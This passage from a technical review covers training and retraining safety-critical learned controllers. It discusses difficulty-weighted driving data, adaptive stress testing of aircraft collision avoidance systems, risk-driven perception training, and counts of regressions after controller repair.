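Driving companies already have many hard scenes in their recordings, so they can give dangerous scenes more weight in training without generating crashes. In *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula*, Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022) used more than 14,000 hours of driving recorded by Waymo's fleet, divided into over five million ten-second segments. In about half of the segments in a random sample they inspected, the Waymo car was the only moving road user.

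Bronstein and colleagues used simulations that Waymo had already run to train a network that predicts whether planners under development at the company would cause a collision or near miss when a segment of recorded driving is simulated. They then sorted the segments into ten equal groups by predicted difficulty and trained a new planner to imitate the recorded driving. This approach relies on different systems struggling in similar situations, as does the failure predictor that Uesato and colleagues trained on weaker versions of a controller.

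The table shows closed-loop results on 20,000 randomly chosen segments, averaged over ten trained planners of each kind. A failure is a collision, leaving the road or leaving the planned route. Progress is the distance covered as a share of the distance in the recording. All but the first version used a tenth of the data.

| Training segments | Share from the hardest tenth | Collisions | All failures | Progress |
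|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1.46% | 3.33% | 81.2% |
| Random | 10% | 1.50% | 3.28% | 81.1% |
| Easiest only | 0% | 4.15% | 5.91% | 81.9% |
| Hardest only | 100% | 1.23% | 3.10% | 78.0% |
| Fixed mixture favoring hard segments | 57% | 1.17% | 3.07% | 80.7% |
| Gradual shift toward hard segments | 10%, rising to about 35% | 1.25% | 2.92% | 80.5% |

Using ten times as much random data made almost no difference, but choosing harder segments reduced collisions overall. On easier segments, however, the planners trained on the hardest tenth or the fixed mixture did no better than the one trained on random segments, and often did worse, especially at staying on the road and the route. The gradual shift largely avoided this problem. Training on the hardest and easiest tenths together also worked well, with a failure rate of 2.94%, but it used twice as much data.

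None of these versions used importance weights. In a further experiment, Bronstein and colleagues updated each group's share every 1,000 training steps, drawing more from groups with a high loss. They then multiplied each loss by p/q raised to a power of 0, 0.5 or 1. When they strongly emphasized high-loss groups, the hardest tenth soon supplied at least 75% of the training segments.

| Power of the weight | Mild emphasis: collisions | Strong emphasis: collisions | Strong emphasis: all failures |
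|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weights) | 1.32% | 1.06% | 2.88% |
| 0.5 | 1.39% | 1.47% | 3.36% |
| 1 (full weights) | 1.63% | 1.99% | 3.93% |

Training with full weights produced more collisions than training on random segments, which gave a collision rate of 1.50%. This is surprising because the weights matched the training objective to the test distribution. Noise is one possible cause. If one group supplies 75% of the segments, the other nine share the remaining 25% and their weights average at least 3.6, so training depends heavily on a few ordinary segments. If losses are similar in size, a weighted batch is only as informative as a random batch less than a third as large.

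The loss itself may also be responsible. It measures how closely the planner imitates recorded driving, and the planner with the lowest average imitation loss does not necessarily have the fewest collisions. Emphasizing hard segments may partly correct for this, and restoring the weights would then undo the correction.

The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths. Bronstein and colleagues also compared two of the planners in busier scenes, where some of the other vehicles reacted. The planner trained on the fixed mixture collided less often than the one trained on random segments (1.16% of runs versus 1.47%), but it also made less progress (75.5% versus 84.6%). Some of the improvement in safety may therefore have come from more hesitant driving.

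### Selecting rare events since 2025

Newer datasets often use models that interpret both images and text to select scenes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset for end-to-end driving, combines such models with handwritten rules to search recordings covering millions of miles. Its categories include construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and animals or furniture on the road. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a model rated more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds on a scale from 1 (normal driving) to 10 (extremely rare and dangerous events). Experts accepted 81.72% of the clips that passed this screening, and the final dataset contains 20,000.

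*nuReasoning* has no category for normal driving. A model trained only on such a dataset would see almost no ordinary scenes, and reweighting could not supply them, so engineers would have to add ordinary recordings. Selection can also create new imbalances. *nuReasoning* reports a separate experiment that limited work zones to 20% of the training data.

A rare scene, such as a work zone on an empty road, may be easy for a particular model, while the same model may repeatedly fail at a common type of turn. *RoboTron-Sim* (2025) therefore separates difficulty from rarity, and adds simulations of both hard and rare situations to real training data.

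*OpenLongTail* (2026) compares the effects of adding random drives, recorded rare events and generated versions of rare events to a model's training data. Its main closed-loop test covers complex intersections, cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones. The test can show whether the extra data helps with rare events, but it would not detect the kind of decline that Bronstein and colleagues found on easy segments.

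Scene selection can also depend on what the policy has already learned. *From Attacks to Curricula* compares three ways of choosing adversarial training scenes. The crash rate in ordinary scenes was 14.70% with a fixed rule, 14.85% with a rule based on past results, and 11.80% when scenes were chosen by how much the policy could still learn from them. The third method also had the highest route completion, at 79.3% compared with 74.5% and 77.1%, so the policy did not avoid crashes simply by completing less of each route. The crash rates varied by one to two percentage points around these averages, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

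## Aircraft collision avoidance

Rarity and difficulty are only rough guides to which training examples matter, because an error in a rare or difficult scene may do no harm. Researchers in aircraft collision avoidance use a more direct method: they calculate how much each error would raise the risk of a collision. The field was also one of the first to use adaptive stress testing (AST).

### Advisories, encounters and near misses

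A collision avoidance system is the last safeguard when air traffic control and the pilots have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft, called intruders, and predicts whether one will come too close. If so, it advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to limit the current climb or descent, typically 20–40 seconds before a possible collision.

Large passenger aircraft carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which relies on handwritten rules. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up the best advisory in a table. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technology, explains how engineers calculate this table. For vertical advisories, each entry covers one combination of relative altitude, the two aircraft's vertical rates, the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.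 The calculation assigns a large penalty to a collision and a smaller one to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. It starts from the moment of a possible collision and works backward to find the expected penalty of every advisory for every combination.

Passenger jets have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours, which is too few to measure safety. Engineers therefore count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Fewer than one in ten NMACs would be an actual collision.

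To simulate NMACs, engineers need an encounter model, which describes how aircraft behave when they are close together. The main US models come from nine months of radar tracks. One part of each model draws the aircraft's starting positions and speeds, and another draws the changes at each later step, preserving relationships such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. The choice of encounters strongly affects the results. In figures quoted by Lee and colleagues, the same version of ACAS X had an NMAC probability of 0.017% on one set of encounters and 1.9% on another. These probabilities were about 20% lower than TCAS's on the first set and 54% lower on the second.

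### Stress testing ACAS X

Lee and colleagues applied AST to prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. The search varied the pilots' acceleration, turns, climbs and descents, with probabilities from an encounter model. After an advisory, each pilot waited five seconds and then followed it exactly, but the search still chose the aircraft's turns and speed. The sensors had no noise, and every aircraft carried the same system.

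The search found a near mid-air collision (NMAC) in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters among three. The starting positions already made an NMAC likely, and the search then chose unfavorable maneuvers, so these figures are not failure rates. Lee and colleagues sorted the failures by hand.

| Kind of NMAC | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Crossing during the pilot's delay | The aircraft swapped altitudes before the pilot responded, so the advised climb started from below the intruder |
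| Fast turns and descents | The aircraft converged too quickly for the advisory to take effect |
| Flying against the advisory | The pilot maneuvered the wrong way during the delay and then complied |
| Sudden vertical acceleration | Two level aircraft were about to pass safely when one accelerated toward the other's altitude |
| Conflicting messages among three aircraft | Messages between pairs of aircraft left all three with the same vertical rate, so they gained no vertical separation |
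| Too little room | An aircraft had one intruder below it and another closing from above |

Most of the NMACs had several causes, and many involved maneuvers that pilots would almost never fly. The conflicting messages were a clearer design fault. The ACAS X team already knew about the problem when Lee and colleagues reported it, and the developers of both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it. NMACs involving sudden acceleration are harder to fix. Earlier advisories would prevent some of them but would also produce more unnecessary alerts, which make pilots trust the system less. Lee and colleagues do not link any particular change in the table to their tests.

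Engineers revise this table by adjusting the costs or the model of aircraft behavior and calculating it again. This is redesign rather than neural retraining, because no network learns from the failed encounters. The process still resembles the retraining loop. According to Katz and colleagues' survey, the developers spent 15 months alternating between simulated tests and changes to the logic, made by hand or with an optimization program. A revised table can also cause new failures, since changing one cost can alter the advisories in many states.

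Lee and colleagues developed a version of AST to find such regressions by running two systems in parallel and rewarding the search when the system under test has an NMAC and the baseline does not. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, starting from 2,700 encounters and keeping the ten best runs from each. They found 28 runs in which only ACAS X had an NMAC, from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, they found 39 runs in which only TCAS had one, from 22 starting positions.

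In one ACAS X failure, two aircraft were approaching each other's altitude at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advised both to level off, but they crossed in altitude before the pilots could respond. It then strengthened the same advisories, which brought the aircraft back together. In the same encounter with TCAS, the system issued no advisory and the aircraft passed safely. Lee and colleagues attribute the failure partly to ACAS X alerting later, which is also how it avoids unnecessary alerts.

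Later tests covered ACAS sXu, a version for small drones that also uses a table and has a smaller NMAC zone of 50 by 15 feet. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues found that deep reinforcement learning was a much more effective search method than tree search. In a related test by Lipkis and Agogino, 97% of the runs controlled by the trained search policy ended in failure. The purpose was again to inform the developers.

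A system that had learned its advisories would be easier to retrain on the failures that adaptive stress testing (AST) finds. *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) used AST to test a learned system that adjusts the speeds of airliners on two crossing routes. In simulations with 30 aircraft, an average of 2.02 came into conflict with another when AST controlled the speed of one aircraft, compared with 1.20 when that aircraft changed speed at random. Some conflicts involved only aircraft following the learned system's advice.

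Guo and colleagues also searched for unsafe settings with every aircraft following the advice. By changing the minimum and maximum airspeeds, they raised the average number of aircraft in conflict to 5.40, compared with at most 2.60 under random settings. They suggest using the failures to refine the system but do not report any retraining. No published study appears to have used failures found by AST to retrain an aircraft collision avoidance system. The closest work is by Pang and colleagues, who fine-tuned the ACAS Xu networks using failures found by fuzzing.

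### Calculating the risk of a perception error

ACAS X gets most of its information from transponders, radio devices that report an aircraft's identity and altitude. Gliders and ultralights may not carry one, so a system that must avoid them needs another sensor, such as a camera. A neural network then has to find an aircraft that may occupy only a few pixels of the image.

In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) developed a way to focus a perception network's training on the errors with the most serious consequences. They use a fixed controller and a simple model of the vehicle's motion to calculate the consequences of a perception error in each state, rather than searching for failed runs.

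The risk function ρ(s, ε) is the expected cost after the perception system makes error ε in state s. Here, the cost depends on how close the two aircraft are in altitude when they lose horizontal separation. Later perception errors also affect the outcome, so calculating ρ requires an estimate of how often they occur. Corso and colleagues estimated this by running an existing detector on 10,000 images.

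The risk function can also be made more cautious, because a new detector will make somewhat different errors. A parameter α sets the fraction of outcomes to ignore, starting with the best. With α = 0, the risk is the average cost over all outcomes. With α = 0.9, it is the average over the worst 10%. As α approaches 1, only the worst possible outcome counts.

The risk function gives each state a weight:

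w(s) = maximum over ε of ρ(s, ε) − ρ(s, 0)

This is the risk after the worst possible error minus the risk after no error. It measures how much a correct estimate would help, which is different from how dangerous the state is. In the aircraft problem, the only error is missing the intruder. Suppose an intruder is approaching at the same altitude, and the calculation gives these illustrative risks:

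| Time until the aircraft meet | Risk if missed now | Risk if detected now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 10 s | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 35 s | 31 | 30 | 1 |

With two seconds left, a collision is unavoidable, so detecting the intruder makes no difference. With 35 seconds left, the system will have many more chances to detect it. The weight is highest when there is just enough time to climb or descend out of danger.

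To create training data, the method draws states at random and keeps each one with a probability proportional to its weight. It would keep the ten-second state 15 times as often as the 35-second state and never keep the two-second state. A simulator then renders a picture of each kept state. Training on every failed run would instead include many pictures taken after the last chance to prevent the collision.

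The second technique changes the loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, estimated state − true state)

The constant λ weights the risk term. This loss can penalize an error in one direction more than an equal error in the other. Suppose a pendulum leans 0.2 radians to the right. If the network estimates 0.4, the controller still pushes it to the left. If the network estimates 0, the controller does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Squared error penalizes both estimates equally, but the risk term penalizes the second more.

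For aircraft detection, the network outputs a confidence between 0 and 1 that an intruder is present. The risk term is the average of the risks of detecting and missing the intruder, weighted by this confidence. Raising the confidence from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the risk by 0.1 × w(s). In the example above, this reduction is 1.5 at ten seconds and zero at two seconds, so training pushes the network hardest to detect the intruder when detection can still help.

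### The pendulum tests

Corso and colleagues first tried both techniques on a simulated pendulum that a controller had to keep within 45° of vertical. A small network estimated the pendulum's angle and speed from two consecutive camera images. The controller never failed when it received the true values. The motor was too weak to stop the fall from some starting states, and the method gave these states little weight.

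They trained five networks of each kind and measured the average time to failure, up to a maximum of 500 steps. With 10,000 noisy training images, the risk-sensitive loss raised the average from 234 steps to 492. In a separate test with only 50 training images, choosing them by weight raised the average from 152 steps to 500, so the pendulum never fell within the limit.

These are the best results from five settings of α, across which the average ranged from 391 to 492 steps for the loss and from 273 to 500 for the weighted data. Performance dropped when α was too high. Assuming that every later error will be as harmful as possible can make failure appear unavoidable from every state, in which case training does not reward accuracy in any of them. The results for the weighted data also varied widely between training runs, so the gains at the less successful settings are uncertain.

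### The aircraft test

Corso and colleagues used the X-Plane flight simulator, as in the TaxiNet tests, with YOLOv5 as the object detector. They trained each network on 10,000 images. For the baseline, they placed the intruding aircraft at random within the camera's view. Once the network detected an intruder, the simulated system received its exact position and speed by radio, so the only possible perception errors were missed aircraft and false alarms. The system then used a table similar to the one in ACAS X to choose whether to climb, descend or do nothing.

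Corso and colleagues simulated 1,000 encounters in which both aircraft flew nearly head-on in straight lines at 45–55 m/s. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision (NMAC) if neither aircraft had reacted. The study defined an NMAC as coming within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically; the usual limits are about 152 m and 30 m. The researchers trained three networks with each method and also measured precision and recall on 1,000 separate images, again with the intruder placed at random.

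| Training method | NMACs compared with baseline | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Risk-sensitive loss | slightly fewer | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| Risk-weighted images | 33% fewer | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.79 | 0.39 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of images. Adding the risk-sensitive loss removed only about 6% of the remaining near mid-air collisions (NMACs), and with three networks per method, that reduction could be due to chance.

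A detector could also prevent NMACs by reporting intruders more readily everywhere, but this would cause more false alarms. The nearly constant precision and recall suggest that this did not happen. The networks found about the same share of intruders as before, but more of the ones that mattered for avoiding NMACs. However, the images in this check all appear to contain an intruder. The sky is usually empty in real flight, so the check does not show how often the system would issue needless advisories. The risk calculation also counts false alarms as harmless, which may be wrong when an unnecessary climb leads toward a third aircraft.

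Unlike many retraining experiments, this one kept the number of training images constant, so the gain did not come from additional data. But Corso and colleagues generated the weighted images with the same ranges of speed and relative heading as the test encounters, whereas the baseline images showed intruders pointing in any direction. Some of the 33% may therefore come from training on mostly head-on views. A comparison with unweighted images from the same kinds of encounter would separate this effect from that of the risk weights.

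The study gives the total number of near mid-air collisions for each method, but not how many encounters the baseline resolved and a risk-driven network did not. The method assumes that each perception error depends only on the current state, so it doesn't cover the detectors in most practical systems, which combine several images to track an intruder.

The same networks later helped to set targets for detectors. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems*, measured how the networks' detection rates fell with distance and built a simplified model from the results. They then looked for combinations of detection rate, range and field of view that kept the NMAC probability below 30% in these difficult encounters. Simulating 10,000 encounters for each of 3,528 combinations took about 35 million runs, and their search method found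 nearly the same set of acceptable combinations with far fewer. Engineers could use such a target to decide whether another round of training is needed.

### Newer detectors

Better detection does not always prevent more near mid-air collisions (NMACs). For *AVOIDDS*, Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) created a public set of 72,000 simulated images that vary in weather, time of day, location and aircraft. They trained one YOLOv8 detector on the full training set and another on 6,944 images from around Palo Alto in good conditions, then ran 8,640 encounters in closed loop. Across conditions, higher detection scores generally went with fewer NMACs. But both detectors scored best on the Boeing 737, the largest of the three aircraft types, and its NMAC rate was between those of the other two. They did not retrain either detector on its failures, although their simulator would make that possible.

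Recent work has moved from simulated to real flight. *Demonstrating ViSafe* (Kapoor, Higgins et al., 2025) describes a system that combines a camera-based detector, AirTrack, with a controller that changes the planned flight path when separation becomes unsafe. In about 80 hours of flight tests, the system avoided intruders approaching at up to 144 km/h. The researchers measured the range within which AirTrack was reliable and designed the controller around that range, rather than retraining AirTrack on risky encounters. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an automated search for conditions in which AirTrack fails, which could supply examples for such retraining.

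Distant drones are even harder to detect. *LRDDv3* (2026) provides 102,532 color images taken in flight, in which some drones cover only 12 pixels. Choosing images by risk cannot help if the drone is too small to detect at the distance where the aircraft must start to turn. In that case, the system needs a better camera or a more maneuverable aircraft.

Weighting perception errors by their consequences has also spread to driving. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains an object detector with a reward that combines detection accuracy with the safety of simulated drives. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) fine-tunes detectors with extra weight on the parts of an object that matter most to the approaching car, such as the near end of a truck. It reports gains in both safety-critical detection and standard accuracy.

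In aviation, a retrained network would also need regulatory approval. Regulators have accepted the rules in TCAS and the table in ACAS X, but Katz and colleagues, in their 2025 survey, expect neural networks to require new certification processes that consider the whole system in which they operate.

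## New failures after retraining

Retraining a network to fix failures can also break cases that worked before, which makes the network harder to certify. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some with stronger evidence than others.

### Why working cases break

A neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so a change that corrects one action usually alters others. A controller with only two weights, w and b, illustrates the problem:

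action = w × input + b

Suppose a neural controller has to handle three inputs, each with its own range of acceptable actions. The table shows the controller's action for each input, with failures in bold.

| Input | Acceptable actions | Original (w = 1.5, b = 0) | Trained on input 2 (w = 2.5, b = 0.5) | Trained on inputs 1 and 2 (w = 4, b = −2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.8 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | **−2.5** |
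| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 | **3** | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 to 6 | **3** | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The original controller fails only at input 2. Gradient descent on that input alone fixes it but breaks input 1, a small case of catastrophic forgetting. Training on inputs 1 and 2 together fixes both but breaks input 0. No values of w and b satisfy all three ranges, so this controller is too small for the task. A third weight, multiplied by the square of the input, would be enough.

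Real networks show signs of forgetting. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) retrained the controller of a simulated underwater vehicle by reinforcement learning, starting each practice run from a state where it had failed. Afterward, a verifier could no longer prove the controller safe from some starting regions where it had previously done so, which lay in the corner farthest from the failures. TaxiNet's specialized model also did worse on the parts of the runway that supplied fewer of its training images.

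The evidence that limited network capacity causes new failures is weaker. Lu and colleagues argue that weights that improve performance from one starting state can worsen it from another. They did not repeat their repairs with larger networks, which would show whether size was the obstacle. Clavière and colleagues' experiments don't show this either, because the tiny networks that failed had never learned the task.

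A changed controller also takes the vehicle into new states, where its actions may be wrong. This could explain why AutoVLA had more collisions in closed loop after its results on fixed inputs improved, but that experiment did not isolate the cause. Working runs can also fail without any change to the weights, and the evidence for this is clearer. Lu and colleagues tested a shield, a program that overrides an underwater vehicle's network when it predicts a violation. The network stayed the same, but 4.9% of 11,090 starting states that had succeeded without the shield failed with it, because the shield mispredicted where the vehicle could go.

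### Repair with preservation

Lu and colleagues (2023) report some of the most direct counts of cases that began failing after retraining. In their first task, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipe for 30 seconds. Their second task was Mountain Car, in which a car must reach the top of a hill within 110 time steps. The engine is too weak for the car to drive straight up, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum.

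The researchers divided the starting states into 2,000 regions for the vehicle and 900 for the car. They used a verifier to try to prove that the controller would succeed from every state in a region. They also simulated 100 random starting states from each region and marked the region as failing if any run failed. Some regions had neither a proof nor an observed failure.

The repair uses simulated annealing, which makes small random changes to all the weights and keeps those that raise a score. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. Without protection, the score is the average robustness value of the failing runs. The protected version adds a barrier term:

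score = average robustness of failing runs + λ × average log(robustness of protected runs)

The protected runs start in regions with a proof. The score drops steeply as a protected run approaches failure, because the logarithm is 0.7 for a robustness value of 2, −2.3 for 0.1 and −4.6 for 0.01. A negative robustness value has no logarithm, so the method uses a large negative number instead, such as −1,000. The constant λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the strength of the protection.

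The barrier term alone would allow new failures. The vehicle had 141 protected regions with 100 runs each, so one new failure would lower the score by only about 1,000 / 14,100 = 0.07. A larger improvement in the failing runs could outweigh that penalty. The method therefore uses an acceptance check to reject any change that makes a protected run fail.

The repair works on one failing region at a time, starting with those closest to passing, and adds each repaired region to the protected set. When the repair finishes, the verifier checks every region again, since 100 successful runs do not prove that a whole region is safe. Running the verifier after each change would take too long, because it averages about 4 minutes per region for the vehicle and 33 minutes for the car.

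| Repair method | Vehicle: failing regions fixed | Vehicle: proofs lost | Car: failing regions fixed | Car: proofs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealing, no protection | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 9 of 141 (6.4%) | 189 of 523 (36.1%) | 29 of 366 (7.9%) |
| Annealing, protected | 730 of 896 (81.4%) | 0 | 123 of 523 (23.5%) | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, protected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Protecting successful runs did not change the number of repairs for the vehicle, but it prevented about a third of the repairs for the car. Gradient ascent, which follows the slope of the score instead of trying random changes, fixed nothing. It found no new weights that kept every protected run successful at any of the three step sizes tested.

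A lost proof does not always mean a real failure. After the vehicle's unprotected repair, 166 regions contained a failed run, the same number that the repair had left unfixed, so none of the sampled runs from the nine regions that lost their proof can have failed. The car's regressions were more serious. After its unprotected repair, 363 regions contained a failed run, but only 334 of them had been failing before. At most 11 of the 29 new failing regions had never had a proof, so at least 18 previously proven regions now contained an observed failure.

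The protected method did not protect regions that had passed every sampled run but had no proof, and nearly all of these failed after the car's repair. After that repair, 410 regions contained a failed run, 10 more than the 400 that remained unfixed. All 366 proven regions kept their proofs, so the 10 must have come from the 11 regions that had passed without a proof.

Lu and colleagues report that protection also increased the repair time, excluding verification, from 27 seconds to 26 minutes for the vehicle and from 15 seconds to 6 minutes for the car. The time grows with the square of the number of regions, so repair is slow when the starting states are divided finely.

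Their 2025 study also tested other repair methods that lack this protection. On Mountain Car, fine-tuning with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, fixed 23.9% of the failing regions, but 89.1% of the proven regions lost their proof. The protected method fixed about as many failing regions. Two methods that imitated a model predictive controller fixed only 4.8% and 6.7% of the failing regions, and with each, about 90% of the proven regions lost their proof.

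Poor training data may explain the imitation methods' results. The model predictive controller succeeded from only 2 of the car's 8,173 failed starting states, which provided 220 training examples. For the underwater vehicle, it succeeded from 471 failed starting states, which provided 14,130 examples, and no region lost its proof after retraining with either imitation method. The vehicle's task was also easier, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the difference.

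### Repair against a population of failures

One of the imitation methods was designed to change the weights as little as possible. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (Dawson and Fan, 2023) and *RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) combine a similar restriction with a search for new failures after every repair. Their method alternates between updating a population of candidate policies and updating a population of failures.

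In RADIUM, J(θ, φ) is the cost of running a policy with weights θ in scenario φ. A run fails if its cost reaches a threshold J*. In a slightly simplified form, the method samples scenarios with a probability proportional to

p(φ) × exp(−max(0, J* − J(θ, φ)))

where p(φ) is the natural probability of the scenario. A failing scenario keeps its full natural probability. One with a cost 3 below the threshold has its probability multiplied by e⁻³, or about 0.05. The search therefore favors likely failures without always returning the single worst one.

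RADIUM then samples repaired policies with a probability proportional to

p(θ; θ₀) × exp(−average of max(0, J(θ, φᵢ) − J*))

where θ₀ is the original policy's weights and the average covers the current failures φᵢ. The first factor is largest near the original weights. If it is a normal distribution, the most probable repair is the one that minimizes

average excess cost + c × (distance from original weights)²

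The constant c controls how strongly the repair keeps the policy close to the original. Once the policy's cost is below the threshold in every sampled failure, lowering it further has no benefit, so there is no reason to move the policy farther from the original.

After each update to the policies, the method searches for failures again, because the old ones may no longer be relevant. In early rounds, it gives the costs little influence and samples mostly from the starting distributions. It then gradually increases the costs' influence, which helps it find several kinds of failure instead of settling on one.

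A retrained network can behave differently even if its weights stay close to the original ones. In the two-weight example, w = 2.5 and b = 0.5 are the closest weights to the original that give an action of 5.5 at input 2, but the controller then fails at input 1. The Mountain Car results show the same problem in a real network. About 90% of the proven regions lost their proof after retraining with the imitation method, even though it limited changes to the weights.

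Searching again after repair gave a more accurate picture of the remaining failures. Dawson and Fan compared the failures that each method found for its final design with the results of 100,000 random tests. Besides the population method, they tried training on random scenarios and alternating gradient descent between the designs and the failures. In the drone-swarm and power-grid tasks, these two methods appeared to have repaired every failure they had found, but the random tests still revealed many failures. The failures found by the population method accurately predicted the worst results of the random tests.

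Dawson and colleagues also tested a one-tenth-scale car that used a depth camera to drive among other vehicles. Repair reduced its failure rate from 4.4% to 0.6% in 1,000 simulated runs. In 20 physical runs, failures fell from five to one, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then searched again for the repaired policy's worst scenario, and the physical car avoided a crash in that scenario too.

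The repair also made the driving more cautious. The task was to overtake two vehicles, but in one simulated example the repaired policy avoided the risky overtaking maneuver that the original had attempted. Dawson and colleagues report only overall failure rates and costs, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### Replaying old data

Replay is a simpler protection that mixes old training data with the new failures. Dawson and Fan proposed a related approach, mixing failures with random scenarios, after finding that training on random scenarios alone sometimes gave a lower average cost. Hanselmann and colleagues' driving experiment provides some evidence for replay, since mixing in the original data helped their planner complete slightly more of its routes, though with slightly more collisions.

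Several experiments with replay still produced regressions. Kang and colleagues' walking robot trained mostly on ordinary steps, yet every retrained version failed in some cases that had worked before. Chakraborty and colleagues kept TaxiNet's original images in the training data, but one region of starting states at Atlanta became unsafe. Replay protects only the situations in the old data, and training to reduce average error can make an old case slightly worse if a new one improves more.

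In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned cruise controllers on failures, replaying safe examples from the original controller, until a verifier could prove them safe. Even so, fine-tuning changed about 97% of the behavior of controllers built from lookup tables and 48% of the behavior of ordinary neural networks. Patching only selected inputs changed 8% of the lookup-table controllers' behavior.

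Every one of these controllers passed the final safety check, so these figures don't count newly broken cases. The changes in the ordinary networks were also small, on average the same size as those from the patches. But even a small change can matter for requirements the safety check leaves out, such as a comfortable ride. When Kresse and colleagues also tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning alone, some of the controllers earned much lower rewards than before, and none became completely safe.

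### Adding skills to a fixed controller

Another way to preserve old behavior is to leave the original network unchanged and add a correction that acts only in certain states. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (Li, Liu and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to two simulated humanoid robots that have to recover from pushes. Each new skill corrects the robot's movements for about 0.4 seconds. A simple classifier, called the entry rule, starts the skill based on the robot's current observations.

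The researchers trained each entry rule to stay off in every state recorded during earlier successful runs. They added a skill only if the robot could use it to recover on its own and still repeated every protected run exactly. If the entry rule is off in the first state of a recorded run, the robot takes the same action as before and reaches the same second state, where the rule is also off, and so on to the end of the run. This protection requires a simulator without randomness and covers only the recorded runs.

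Li and colleagues tested two motions on each robot, using 48 pushes per motion, none of which they had used in training. Adding skills in two rounds raised the number of recoveries from 60 to 122 out of 192, and the robots still recovered from all 60 pushes they had handled before.

Removing the restriction on the entry rules raised the total to 144, but 8 of 83 protected runs no longer finished successfully, and another 38 finished but followed a different path. The new skills had started to act in situations the robot already handled. Shared weights cannot explain these failures, because the old network and skills had not changed. The version that broke protected runs would have looked better if judged only by overall success rate.

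The protected version also had regressions. In one of the four tests, adding the first skill made the controller fail a recovery that the original had managed, and adding the second restored it. The researchers had planned to accept no such losses at any stage, but raised the limit to two after seeing the result. In a separate set of 12 pushes, the final version gained two recoveries and lost one.

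### How often studies count regressions

The table lists the studies that report how many cases the system handled correctly before retraining but failed afterward. The studies define a case differently, so their percentages are only roughly comparable.

| Study | System | Failing cases fixed | Working cases broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues (2023), no protection | Underwater vehicle | 81.4% | 6.4% |
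| Lu and colleagues (2023), no protection | Mountain Car | 36.1% | 7.9% |
| Lu and colleagues (2023), protected | Underwater vehicle | 81.4% | 0% |
| Lu and colleagues (2023), protected | Mountain Car | 23.5% | 0% of proven regions |
| Lu and colleagues (2025), soft actor-critic | Mountain Car | 23.9% | 89.1% |
| Lu and colleagues (2025), imitation | Mountain Car | 4.8% and 6.7% | about 90% |
| Kang and colleagues, six versions | Walking robot | 63–88% | 0.9–2.0% |
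| *Aligning Multi-Trajectory Supervision* | Driving model | 93 scenes | 20 scenes |
| Li and colleagues, protected | Humanoid robots | 47% | 0% |

A small percentage in the last column can still cancel out the repairs. Kang and colleagues' robot originally failed 16 of 1,000 cases. If retraining fixes 75% of those, it removes 12 failures, and breaking just 1.2% of the other 984 cases adds 12 new ones. In general, retraining lowers the failure rate only if

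share of working cases broken < share of failing cases fixed × failure rate / (1 − failure rate)

For a system that fails once in 10,000 runs, a repair that fixes 75% of the failures raises the overall failure rate if it causes failures in more than about one in 13,000 runs that previously succeeded. The rarer the original failures, the harder it is to find such regressions by random testing.

The main results of twelve other retraining studies are overall failure or collision rates. Five of these are the TaxiNet study by Fremont et al., the controller studies by Lyu et al., Pang et al., and Gangopadhyay et al., and the V-formation study. The other seven are driving studies: AdvSim, RADIUM, and those by Hanselmann et al., Doreste et al., Luo et al., Seyam et al., and Theocharous et al. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu et al., 2025) also describes the benefit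 of retraining as a higher safety rate. Its method retrains a controller, and a function meant to prove the controller safe, on violations that a monitor detects while the system runs.

The overall failure rate after retraining still limits how many failures can be new. RADIUM's repaired car failed in 0.6% of simulated runs, so at most 0.6% of the scenarios can be new failures. TaxiNet's best model failed in 14% of runs, so the limit is much higher.

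The same limit applies to individual images. Byun and colleagues' MobileNet version of TaxiNet got 0.14% of test images wrong after retraining on random images, so its negative flip rate can be no higher than that. The car detectors retrained by Dreossi and colleagues made far more errors, and readers cannot tell from their average precision and recall how many were new. Researchers who run the old and new versions on the same test cases already have the data to count regressions, and need only publish the result for each case.

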